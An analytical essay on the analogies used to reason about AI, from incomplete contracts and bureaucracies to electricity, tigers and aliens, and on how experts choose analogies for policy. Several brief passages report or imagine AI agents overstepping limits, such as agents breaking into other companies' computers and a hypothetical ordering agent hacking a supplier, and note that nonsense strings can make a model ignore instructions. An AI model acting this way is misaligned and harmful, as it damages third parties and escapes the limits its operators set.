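Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. In a corporation, managers are agents of the shareholders and principals to their own staff. A complete contract would specify what the agent should do in every situation, with rewards that made it worth doing. Real contracts are incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation or measure everything that matters.

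In 2018 the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that the reward developers give an AI system is an incomplete contract too. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models. A complete contract would need the right score for every possible answer to every request. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, so developers can score only a tiny sample. They would also have to turn human values into numbers, which would be difficult even for a single answer.

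The American bank Wells Fargo pressed its branch staff to sell more accounts to each customer, and they opened millions of accounts that customers may never have authorized. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had analyzed the kind of problem that arises when a principal rewards the part of a job that is easy to count. Suppose a teacher willingly works ten hours a day and doesn't mind how she divides them between drilling pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity. Even the smallest bonus for test scores gives her a reason to spend all ten hours on drills. If the school can't measure curiosity, it may do better to pay her a flat salary.

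The practice of paying teachers a flat salary suggests that AI developers should be wary of training hard on a reward that leaves out something important. They already do something similar when they penalize a chatbot for drifting too far from the model they started with. But a flat salary works because the teacher is willing to teach without a bonus, whereas a neural network that starts from random weights learns nothing without an error signal. The lesson applies better to a language model that has already learned reasonable behaviour from human text, because weak rewards leave more of that behaviour in place.

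Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield focused on how people fill the gaps in contracts. If someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom supply the missing term. They therefore proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps in the same way.

Language models have since made part of this much easier, because they have learned a lot about law and custom from text and can usually work out that nobody wants a broken vase. But the worker also avoids breaking it because he cares what other people think of him and would have to pay for the damage. A model that can state the implied term won't necessarily act on it, because understanding a goal is different from having it. When a job is divided among agents, an agent that sees only its own part may also not know which implied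 terms apply to the whole.

Contract theory is more useful here than the other two arguments because it requires only that one party rewards another for something easier to measure than what it wants. The AI system doesn't have to resemble a company as a whole. Economists have studied which remedies work under which conditions, and alignment researchers can check whether each condition holds for AI.

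### Markets and bureaucracies

All of these arguments treat AI systems as agents. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think this is a mistake. They compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A baker who sees the price of wheat rise can use less wheat without knowing about a drought abroad. The price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though it leaves out almost all the detail. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing, so someone who asks it for help with a job application indirectly draws on thousands of earlier applicants.

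This comparison explains two problems that a comparison with a person would not. Developers train a model to do well on average, so it tends to be least reliable in situations that were rare in its data. People whose interests depend on a simplified summary also have reason to manipulate it. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators mixed good grain with worse so that the mixture barely qualified for the better grade, at the farmers' expense. Similarly, if senior officials start to rely on AI-written reports about their subordinates, the subordinates can slant the documents that the model summarizes.

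The analogy also suggests remedies. Societies developed libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks, though only after long political efforts. Similar remedies for AI don't depend on whether it has goals of its own.

Comparing AI to a market fits a chatbot that answers questions better than a system that works by itself for hours. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that bigger models would still be fundamentally different from intelligent agents, although they allowed that other kinds of AI might one day be agents. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi still called it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But an AI agent checks the result of each step and tries something else if it fails, whereas a market price has no process for finding another way to sell wheat to a buyer who can't afford it. Some AI agents have broken into other companies'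 computers by trying again in this way. A model trained to predict text can be part of an agent of this kind, so its training method doesn't settle whether the whole system behaves like an agent. A company is a closer match than a market in this respect because it can also make and revise plans.

Farrell and Shalizi cite research suggesting that models turn into "hot messes" as they reason for longer. If this is true of current agents, a long-running agent may fail more like a badly organized office than a determined opponent. But agents can complete increasingly long tasks on their own, so they must be staying coherent for longer too.

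A system can also cause a catastrophe without being an agent. Farrell and Shalizi describe how provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, so the central authorities took grain that people needed to eat, and more than 30 million starved. No one had to intend those deaths, and the bureaucracy didn't need goals of its own to cause them. So even if AI models are social technologies, there is reason to worry about what happens when governments rely on them.

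## Ordinary technology or another mind

People who expect AI to change society gradually tend to compare it with electricity or steam power. Those who fear it more often compare it with something that has a mind, such as a tiger or an alien. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks the dispute comes down to whether AI is "normal" in the way earlier inventions were. The choice of analogy can settle much of the argument before it starts, because comparing AI with electricity leaves out the question of what it might want, while comparing it with a tiger leaves out how long offices will take to reorganize around it.

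### Why electricity took so long

Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that people use across most of the economy. Steam power was another. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts it with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. The argument from these technologies to AI runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose technology raises output a lot only after firms and institutions reorganize around it.
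2. Reorganizing takes decades, because people have to learn new work, replace old equipment and agree on new rules.
3. AI also requires this kind of reorganization.
4. AI will therefore transform the economy over decades, which gives people time to adapt.

Factory electrification is the usual example. The light bulb dates from 1879, but in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to figures from the economist Paul David in *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all its machines through rotating shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. Managers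 could then arrange machines in the order of the work, but they often needed a new building to do it.

The delay shows up in the productivity statistics. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compare American manufacturing output with the labour and capital that went into it. Output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. At those rates, it rose by more than 62% in the 1920s, compared with less than 35% over the previous thirty years.

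The prior association is well documented, and historians know why it held, but only some of the causes of delay apply to AI. A factory owner had to wait for a power line and pay for motors, whereas an office worker can use a new AI model over an existing internet connection on the day it comes out. A hospital still has to decide who checks the model's work and who answers for its mistakes, and a better model doesn't speed up those decisions. Other technologies also spread much faster than electricity. Most American adults had a smartphone about six years after the first iPhone, so the forecast depends partly on which inventions belong in the reference class.

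### Normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean trivial. They separate the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, their adoption by individual users, and the adaptation of organizations and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and adaptation is usually the slowest. They call their thesis a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for treating AI as a tool that people control.

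In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) applies the argument to software engineers. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else, engineers would finish projects only 1.5 times as fast. This may help explain why Anthropic's engineers can merge eight times as much code without becoming eight times as productive.

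Narayanan also distinguishes accuracy from reliability. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can let it do those unsupervised. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, so somebody has to check all its work. His team found that agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

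Estimates of how quickly people are adopting AI depend on what one counts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite earlier figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even if AI had doubled people's output during those hours, total output would have risen by 3.5% at most.

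Surveys of who uses AI can mislead in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but the survey counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, goes further and calls people's adoption of generative AI "boring".

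Some jobs that people expected AI to eliminate have survived. About ten years ago, Hinton predicted that radiologists would be all but extinct within five years. In his 2026 talk, Narayanan points out that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and that their numbers have grown, partly because people want more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper. The number of translators has stayed roughly stable, even though AI came close to matching them nearly a decade ago.

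This evidence counts against anyone who expected AI to replace these workers quickly, but it does little to show whether Narayanan and Kapoor or their opponents are right. Someone who expects a sudden change once AI can do whole jobs also expects small gains until then, so the evidence is about equally probable on both views. It would be stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor if AI could do nearly everything a company's staff do and productivity still rose slowly for ten years.

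How much AI will raise productivity is also uncertain, and may depend on which invention it resembles. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether it is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions and new ways of working, and the microscope improved research. If AI is like the microscope, its main effect may come through discoveries that take years to show up in productivity statistics.

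### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that even if AI's impact is gradual, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. That seems right. We can infer little about a technology's eventual effects from how fast it spreads, and a slow transition could still leave machines doing all the work.

The Industrial Revolution may be a poor guide to whether people will find new jobs after AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains. If machines take over that work too, it isn't clear what people would do next. This difference is critical for anyone who expects new jobs to appear because they always have. Narayanan answers that people will steer AI, as a ship's crew steered once engines had replaced the rowers, but steering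 is also brain work. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that developers can automate any task by paying people to record themselves doing it and training on the recordings. Whether that would work for judgment is an open question, and the ship analogy doesn't help answer it because ships' engines never learned to navigate.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of imminent superintelligence, replied that people are unlikely to be near the limit of forecasting ability, because evolution on the African savanna never selected for that skill.

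In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends more on training and tools, including AI, than on biology. They also think forecasting is unlike chess, where sheer calculation gives a computer a decisive advantage. In their view, a trained team with fairly simple software can already get almost all the useful information out of the available data.

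This answer makes the prediction harder to test. If the human forecasters are allowed to use AI, a tie between them and an AI working alone could mean that the people added nothing. The prediction about persuasion is also hard to test, because researchers would have to decide what is in each person's interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They still doubt that self-improvement would be enough for superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, new medicines need clinical trials that often take 10 to 15 years, no matter how intelligent their designer is. This is a good reason to expect some benefits to arrive slowly.

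The slow spread of electricity is a weaker reason to expect safety. A dynamo could do little harm to the economy until many factories had one, but a single AI system can break into a computer network before anyone has adopted it, as several did during tests in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that someone can accept one without the other. Their case for safety is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard. The history of electricity is no evidence for that, because electric motors had no ability to search for ways around their controls.

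### Gorillas and tiger cubs

Comparisons with minds also have premises that speakers tend to leave out. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls one such comparison the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do, because people are more intelligent. If we build something more intelligent than ourselves, our survival may depend on what it does.

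The gorilla analogy depends on a hidden premise that the more intelligent species has drives of its own. People clear forests and hunt because they want land, food and money, and those wants come from drives that evolved in our ancestors. A species with our intelligence but no wants would have left the gorillas alone. A language model has no inherited desire for land. One can appeal to instrumental convergence instead, but that argument rests on a claim about what most goals have in common, and the gorillas only illustrate it.

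People have also protected gorillas. There were about 680 mountain gorillas in 2008 and more than 1,000 a decade later, largely because of conservation. So the comparison is better evidence that we would lose control than that we would die. Gorillas also had no say in what humans came to want, whereas AI developers have some influence over what their systems do.

Hinton's tiger cub analogy also depends on evolved drives that rearing doesn't remove. A neural network starts from random numbers, so it has no wild nature before training. But developers usually train a language model in two steps. They first train it to predict an enormous amount of human text, which includes threats and frauds as well as kindness, and then use much less data to make it helpful and polite. If the text leaves dispositions that the later training only covers up, the comparison would be quite close, with the text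 corresponding to the tiger's inheritance and the later training to its rearing. Researchers can test whether this happens, but only by studying models.

### Mothers and children

In August 2025 Hinton offered a more hopeful comparison at a conference in Las Vegas. He said that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that developers should build something like maternal instincts into AI. He overstated the point, since a cat can also get its owner to feed it, but his example does refute the claim that a more capable mind never serves a less capable one.

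The argument assumes, without saying so, that an AI could care as a mother does without a mother's biology. Pregnancy and birth change a mother's hormones and brain, and natural selection favoured these changes because babies with attentive mothers were more likely to survive. A language model has read millions of descriptions of motherly love and can write a convincing one, but it has no hormones. Care may be possible on some other basis, but the comparison doesn't identify one, so it gives developers an aim without much reason to think they can achieve it.

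A motherly AI may not be quite the right aim, either. A good mother takes scissors away from her child even when the child objects. A motherly AI might likewise override what its developers and users intended whenever it thought it knew better, so it would not be aligned in the usual sense. Mothers also tend to favour their own children over other people's, and it isn't obvious which people an AI would treat as its children.

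Other people compare AI systems with children whom we raise to share our values. This comparison assumes that an AI system's upbringing resembles a child's. A child spends years among people stronger than she is, needs their help, and learns that they remember how she treated them. Inherited dispositions also help her learn from them. A language model gets far more text than any child could read, so the comparison works well for knowledge of human customs. But most of the model's training happens before it deals with anybody, and it has never depended on a playmate's goodwill. A developer can also run a million copies of a badly trained model, which has no parallel in raising a child.

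Some writers compare AI to children to make a moral point. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as our descendants, who would eventually take over from us. Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them and inherit what they own. But they don't accept being killed by their children for the inheritance, so the comparison can't show that human extinction would be acceptable.

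### Aliens

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell begins her *Science* essay, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), by quoting Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote that the arrival of large language models felt "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" that could communicate in an eerily human way. Import AI's *Into the mist* (2026) applied the comparison to Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to one another, and described a future internet where people come across "a hundred thousand aliens" deep in conversation.

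The comparison to aliens fits worst on shared history, since aliens would have none with us. Language models learned from our letters, laws and jokes, and the agents on Moltbook mostly wrote in ordinary English. The comparison works better for how the models operate inside, which nobody fully understands, and for some of their mistakes. For example, a string of characters that looks like nonsense to a person can make a model ignore its instructions.

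Russell uses aliens to argue that people should prepare for powerful newcomers. He imagines that a superior civilization emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replies with an out-of-office message. This argument doesn't depend on whether the aliens share our history. But people are building AI and could in principle stop, whereas they could do nothing to keep the aliens from coming.

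### Products that act

In a passage reproduced in RightsTech's *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), Mitchell writes that the variety of metaphors reveals how deeply experts disagree about language models. She quotes the view that "metaphors are all we have for the moment to circle that black box", but she doesn't recommend one metaphor over the rest. Her essay shows how much of the field's everyday vocabulary, such as "learning" and "agent", comes from comparisons with people. Someone who thinks of a model as a mind will naturally give it an exam written for people and interpret a high score as they would a person's. But a person who passes a law exam can usually do many other things that the exam doesn't test, and a model that passes may not be able to do them.

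No single analogy covers current AI systems, because they are both products and agents. A company sells a model, updates it and withdraws it from sale, as it would a car. Given a goal, the same model can plan, detect that a step has failed and try another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy, within limits set by human design and use. The term leaves open whether the system has anything like human intentions. It is a useful description of most agents today, but it would no longer fit an agent that got around those limits.

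It therefore makes sense to choose an analogy for each question separately. Electricity is a reasonable guide to how long insurance companies will take to reorganize around AI, but a poor one to what an agent will do when it meets an obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor allow something similar in a footnote, where they distinguish their thesis from the question of whether a user should think of a particular system as a tool or an intern.

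The freedom to use different analogies for different questions is easy to abuse, as arguments about copyright show. *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* quotes Michiel A. Smit's point that if AI is like a brain, then training it on books is just learning, which copyright law does not forbid. If AI is like a camera, then whoever uses it should own the copyright in the output. An AI company could use the brain analogy to defend its training and the camera analogy to argue that users own the output. To be consistent, it would have to explain which difference between training and generating output justifies switching analogies.

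### Who pays for the harm

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that panic about rogue minds and utopian hype both rest on faulty metaphors that mislead lawmakers. But a judge who avoids grand language still has to fit a new case into an existing legal category, and most of these comparisons correspond to one.

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to manage its orders, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to get a delivery sooner. The supplier loses a week's business and sues. The table gives the rough rule that many English-speaking countries apply to each source.

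| If the agent is like | Who usually pays | What the supplier has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defective product | The developer | The agent had a defect, and the defect caused the loss |
| An employee | The shop | The agent did wrong in the course of the shop's work |
| A tiger | The shop, as its keeper | The agent caused the loss; it is no defence that the shop was careful |
| A child | The shop, but only if it was careless | The shop failed to supervise the agent properly |
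| An independent adult | The agent, which has no money | Nothing that would help |

Treating the agent as a product makes the developer pay for the break-in, which gives it a reason to build safer agents. Treating the agent as an employee or a tiger makes the shop pay, which gives the shop a reason to watch the agent closely or not use one. A lawmaker can therefore ask directly who could have prevented the break-in most cheaply. The answer is probably the developer if the agent tends to break into computers wherever it works, and the shop if the shop gave the agent passwords and told it to get the delivery by any means.

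The European Union has partly adopted the comparison of AI to a product. Its revised product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. But it mainly compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a supplier that had only lost business would have to rely on other laws.

In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a smaller case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. Air Canada would probably also have lost if the tribunal had compared the chatbot to an employee. A case like the supplier's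 is harder because the shop and the developer could each blame the other, and whether the AI is treated as a product or an employee could then decide which of them pays.

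## How experts and policymakers choose analogies

The choice of analogy can determine who pays for harm. Psychologists have studied how people choose analogies since about 1980. They have found that people tend to recall cases that are superficially similar to the one in front of them, even though they prefer cases with the same underlying structure when they can see both. Most of the subjects were students, and few of the studies concern AI.

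### What people recall

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour also kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays harm neither. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some of the students had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups down many roads at once, because mines on the roads would blow up a large force.

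| What the students had | Found the answer |
| --- | --- |
| No story | 8% of 50 |
| The story, with advice that it might help | 76% of 47 |
| The story, memorized along with two unrelated ones, and no hint | 20% of 15 |
| The same three stories, with a hint that one might help | 92% of 12 |

The students in the last two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, but most of those without a hint didn't notice that it was relevant. The groups were small, but other experiments showed the same pattern. Pedone (2001) summarizes this work and Gick and Holyoak's 1983 follow-up: about 10% of people solve the problem without a story, about 30% solve it after reading one, and roughly another 50% solve it once told to use the story.

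Reading the story also made students less likely to suggest other ideas. Of the students who read no story, 28% suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress. In another experiment, students first had to work out how the general could win. Some proposed sending small groups down one road, one after another, and 42% of these students then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. Spreading the rays out over time doesn't work, because the healthy tissue still gets as much radiation as the tumour. Someone who thinks of AI as nuclear material might similarly come up with inspections quickly and never consider liability insurance, though nobody seems to have tested this.

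Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, measured what people recall separately from what they consider a good match. Thirty students read 32 short stories. About a week later, they read 18 new ones and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. In one original story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him feathers for his arrows, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The new story might have the same plot with different characters, such as a country that sells computers to an enemy whose missiles have missed it. Or it might have similar characters and a different plot, such as an eagle who gives a sportsman feathers and is later killed by a bolt fitted with them.

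Students recalled the original story 78% of the time when the two stories had similar characters, but only 44% of the time when they had the same plot. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well someone could draw conclusions about one story from the other. Pairs with the same plot averaged 4.40, and pairs with similar characters averaged 2.80. Students therefore usually failed to recall the kind of match they rated higher.

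People who discuss AI may also think first of cases that resemble it on the surface. A chatbot talks, so it brings to mind film robots, aliens and clever children. A school looks nothing like a chatbot, but paying teachers a bonus for test scores may have more in common with how developers train one. One remedy is to compare two cases and work out what they share before searching memory for a third. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found in *Reviving inert knowledge* that this kind of abstraction helps people recall past events with the same structure.

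### Experts in their own field

Knowing a subject well seems to help people reject bad analogies more than it helps them think of good ones. In a 1988 study by Laura Novick, which Gentner and colleagues summarize, expert and novice mathematicians worked through practice problems and later got a new one. Both groups often started by recalling a practice problem that only looked similar, but the experts dropped it sooner.

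The psychologist Kevin Dunbar got a more encouraging result by sitting in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s. The scientists used analogies often, and matched cases by their underlying mechanisms more than subjects in psychology experiments do. Most of their analogies were to something close to the problem, such as a similar gene in another organism. That kind of inference often works because both organisms inherited the gene from a common ancestor. The scientists used remote comparisons mostly to explain ideas.

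Expertise may not be the only reason experts' analogies tend to rely on causal likenesses. *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) cites research in which ordinary participants invented analogies to support a political view, and these also tended to rely on causal likenesses. People may do better when they can choose any source than when they have to notice that an experimenter's story is relevant.

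An AI researcher who reasons from a small neural network to a larger one is in much the same position as Dunbar's biologists. But a researcher who compares AI with uranium is drawing on a field outside their own. Knowing how neural networks work helps them judge the AI half of the comparison. To find a critical disanalogy, they also have to know why nuclear controls worked, and few people are experts in both fields.

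### Munich and Vietnam

Two analogies have dominated American foreign policy. People cite the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, to argue for standing up to aggressors. They cite Vietnam to argue for staying out of foreign wars.

Thomas Gilovich's *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) tested whether irrelevant details could bring the lessons of past wars to mind. He asked 42 political science students what the United States should do when an aggressive country threatens a small democracy. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students who read the version that echoed the Second World War recommended a more forceful response, although the details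 had no bearing on whether force would work.

Professionals made the same kind of mistake. In two related studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly if the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. The samples were very small, but the results give little reason to think that experience protects people. A name like "Manhattan Project 2" could have a similar effect on officials deciding what to do about AI.

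People who accept the same analogy may match its parts to different things. During the Gulf War of 1991, the psychologists Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak asked students who George Bush was if Saddam Hussein was Hitler. Students who answered Franklin Roosevelt usually matched the United States of 1991 with the United States of the 1940s, while those who answered Churchill tended to match it with Britain. Each set of answers was fairly consistent, but slanted accounts of the Second World War could push students towards one or the other. Two people who agree that AI is like nuclear weapons could likewise disagree about whether an AI company corresponds to a weapons laboratory or to a nuclear state.

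It's harder to show that analogies change what governments do. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong made the best-known case in *Analogies at War* (1992), which examines the American decisions of 1965 to escalate in Vietnam. Officials often compared Vietnam with the Korean War. That comparison suggested that American troops could save the South, but also that attacking the North too heavily might bring in China, as had happened in Korea in 1950. Khong argued that the comparison explains why the officials escalated gradually, while a general wish to stop communism does not. One official, George Ball, objected that an army had invaded South Korea across a border, whereas South Vietnam also faced a rebellion at home. This disanalogy was critical, but Ball didn't persuade his colleagues.

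Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, reached a different conclusion about members of Congress. They thought ideology and party mostly determined members' decisions, which members then justified by citing Munich or Vietnam. Both accounts could be right, because Khong studied private deliberations, while members of Congress speak in public, where they have a stronger motive to persuade. Members also have some reason to expect analogies to persuade people. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) report three experiments, with 4,444 Americans in total, in which analogies increased the public's confidence in leaders' foreign policy decisions.

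Most of what AI experts say about nuclear weapons or evolution is public. Someone who mentions the Manhattan Project in a speech may have reached their view of AI by thinking about it, or may have chosen the example afterwards because audiences know it. We usually can't tell which from the speech.

Ghilani and colleagues tested whether lessons from history change people's predictions. Some participants read that the Second World War happened because the Allies had been too harsh on Germany at Versailles in 1919. Others read that it happened because the Allies had been too soft at Munich. They all then read a fake news article that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either harsh or soft, and predicted what Iran would do. Participants who applied the lesson should have expected a worse outcome when the policy in the article matched the mistake they had read about.

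Among 132 students, mostly Belgian, predictions were about 12 points more pessimistic when the two matched, on a scale from −100 to 100. In a replication with 392 British adults, the average difference was close to zero. Across all four studies, the effect was only 0.08 standard deviations, but it was 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. So a historical lesson may influence a legislator who is new to AI slightly more than one who has followed it for years, but neither is likely to change their forecast much after reading a single text.

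Repetition may matter more. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* says that officials rarely have time to study history, so a few overused analogies get most of the attention, and few people who mention Munich know it in detail. The AI debate also has overused analogies, and many people who use them probably heard them from someone else. If so, the experiments on memory better describe how an analogy enters the debate than how it spreads.

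### Forecasting from several cases

When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied on a comparison with the Welsh port of Milford Haven, which they thought was the most similar site, and looked no further. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (working paper 2004, journal article 2007), Green and Armstrong use this example to argue that people tend to stop searching once they find an analogy that supports their forecast.

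They also retell a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school course in Israel. His team expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a member with long experience of such projects to think of similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this but didn't use it until Kahneman asked. The project took eight years. This is only one anecdote, and people retell it because the similar projects turned out to be a good guide.

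Green and Armstrong tested a more formal version of Kahneman's question. They wrote up eight real disputes, including a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and disguised those that had already happened. Experts chose from between three and six possible outcomes for each. Some used whatever method they liked. The others followed these steps:

1. Describe as many similar disputes as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
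2. List how each one resembles the dispute in question and how it differs, and rate the overall similarity from 0 to 10.
3. Note which of the possible outcomes is closest to what happened in each case.

The researchers then used a fixed rule, which was to forecast the outcome of whichever case the expert had rated most similar.

| How the forecast was made | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Chance | 28% |
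| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, experts with only one analogy | 38% |
| Structured analogies, experts with two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Experts who had worked on conflicts for at least five years did no better than those with less experience. It helped more if an expert had been personally involved in the case they argued from, or knew someone who had been. Experts also did worse when they overruled their own analogies. In the 22 cases where their forecast contradicted the analogies they had just listed, only 25% of the forecasts were correct, while the fixed rule would have got 45% right.

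The study covers only eight disputes, the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random, and the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Listing more analogies may not have caused the higher accuracy. The rule normally used only the top-rated analogy, and when Green and Armstrong pooled all the analogies, accuracy fell to about 40%. Experts who could list several analogies may have had a better one to choose from, or may just have known more.

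In 2012 Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer studied private equity investments and film revenues, and argued more strongly for using a set of cases. They said that a single recalled case tends to bias a forecast, and that people should average over a wider set and give the closer cases more weight. Most questions about AI are more like disputes than films. Averaging may suit films better, because there are many comparable films and anyone can look up their revenues.

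### A forecast about an AI law

Suppose the US Congress passes its first safety law for the most capable AI models. Will it require developers to get government approval before they release one? In the structured method, an organizer would first decide which cases count, such as technologies for which Congress has passed a dedicated safety law. Experts would then list cases and rate how similar each is to AI. Someone else would fill in what each law required only after the experts had finished their ratings. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

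| Source | Main likeness to AI | Main difference | Similarity | What the first law required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial chemicals, 1976 | New products appear faster than anyone can test them | Thousands of makers | 7 | Notice to the government, but no approval |
| Nuclear power plants, 1954 | Few makers, and a feared large accident | No commercial plants yet | 6 | Approval |
| Cars, 1966 | Already in wide use | Well-understood crashes | 5 | Safety standards, but no approval |
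| Medicines, 1906 | Buyers can't judge the safety for themselves | Usually harm only the person who takes them | 5 | Honest labels, but no approval |
| Aircraft, 1926 | Makers who wanted some rules | Few customers yet | 4 | Approval |

Chemicals have the highest rating, so the forecast is that the law won't require approval. But someone who rated nuclear power at 7 and chemicals at 6 would get the opposite answer. The method doesn't settle this disagreement, but it lets the two sides argue specifically about whether the number of developers matters more than how quickly they release new models.

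In the table, Congress required approval only for the two technologies that few people were using yet. Perhaps it is easier to impose approval on an industry before it has millions of customers. If so, this supports the forecast, because AI is already in wide use. But it is easy to find a pattern in five cases after seeing how they turned out, and this one would need testing on others, such as pesticides and medical devices. Congress can also follow a first law with a stricter one. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed about a hundred people, it required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

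Someone who already knows these laws could bias the list or the ratings without meaning to. This is a good reason to use several experts, and Green and Armstrong suggest at least five. Their results also suggest looking for people who have worked on one of the older laws, and such people exist for aircraft and chemicals. But for a question such as whether a superintelligence would escape human control, nobody has direct experience of a close case.

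### Where analogies affect AI policy

Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies, lists the language of AI safety and the differences between experts' and the public's metaphors as neglected research subjects. The evidence on how experts choose analogies therefore comes mainly from other fields, and it may not fully apply to AI. For example, the tumour problem has a known answer, and Green and Armstrong could check their experts' forecasts against what had happened. People who argue about superintelligence get no such feedback, so they are less able to learn which of their analogies mislead them.

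Scholars have paid more attention to the effects of analogies than to how people choose them. In a review of 55 frames, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which analogies can influence policy.

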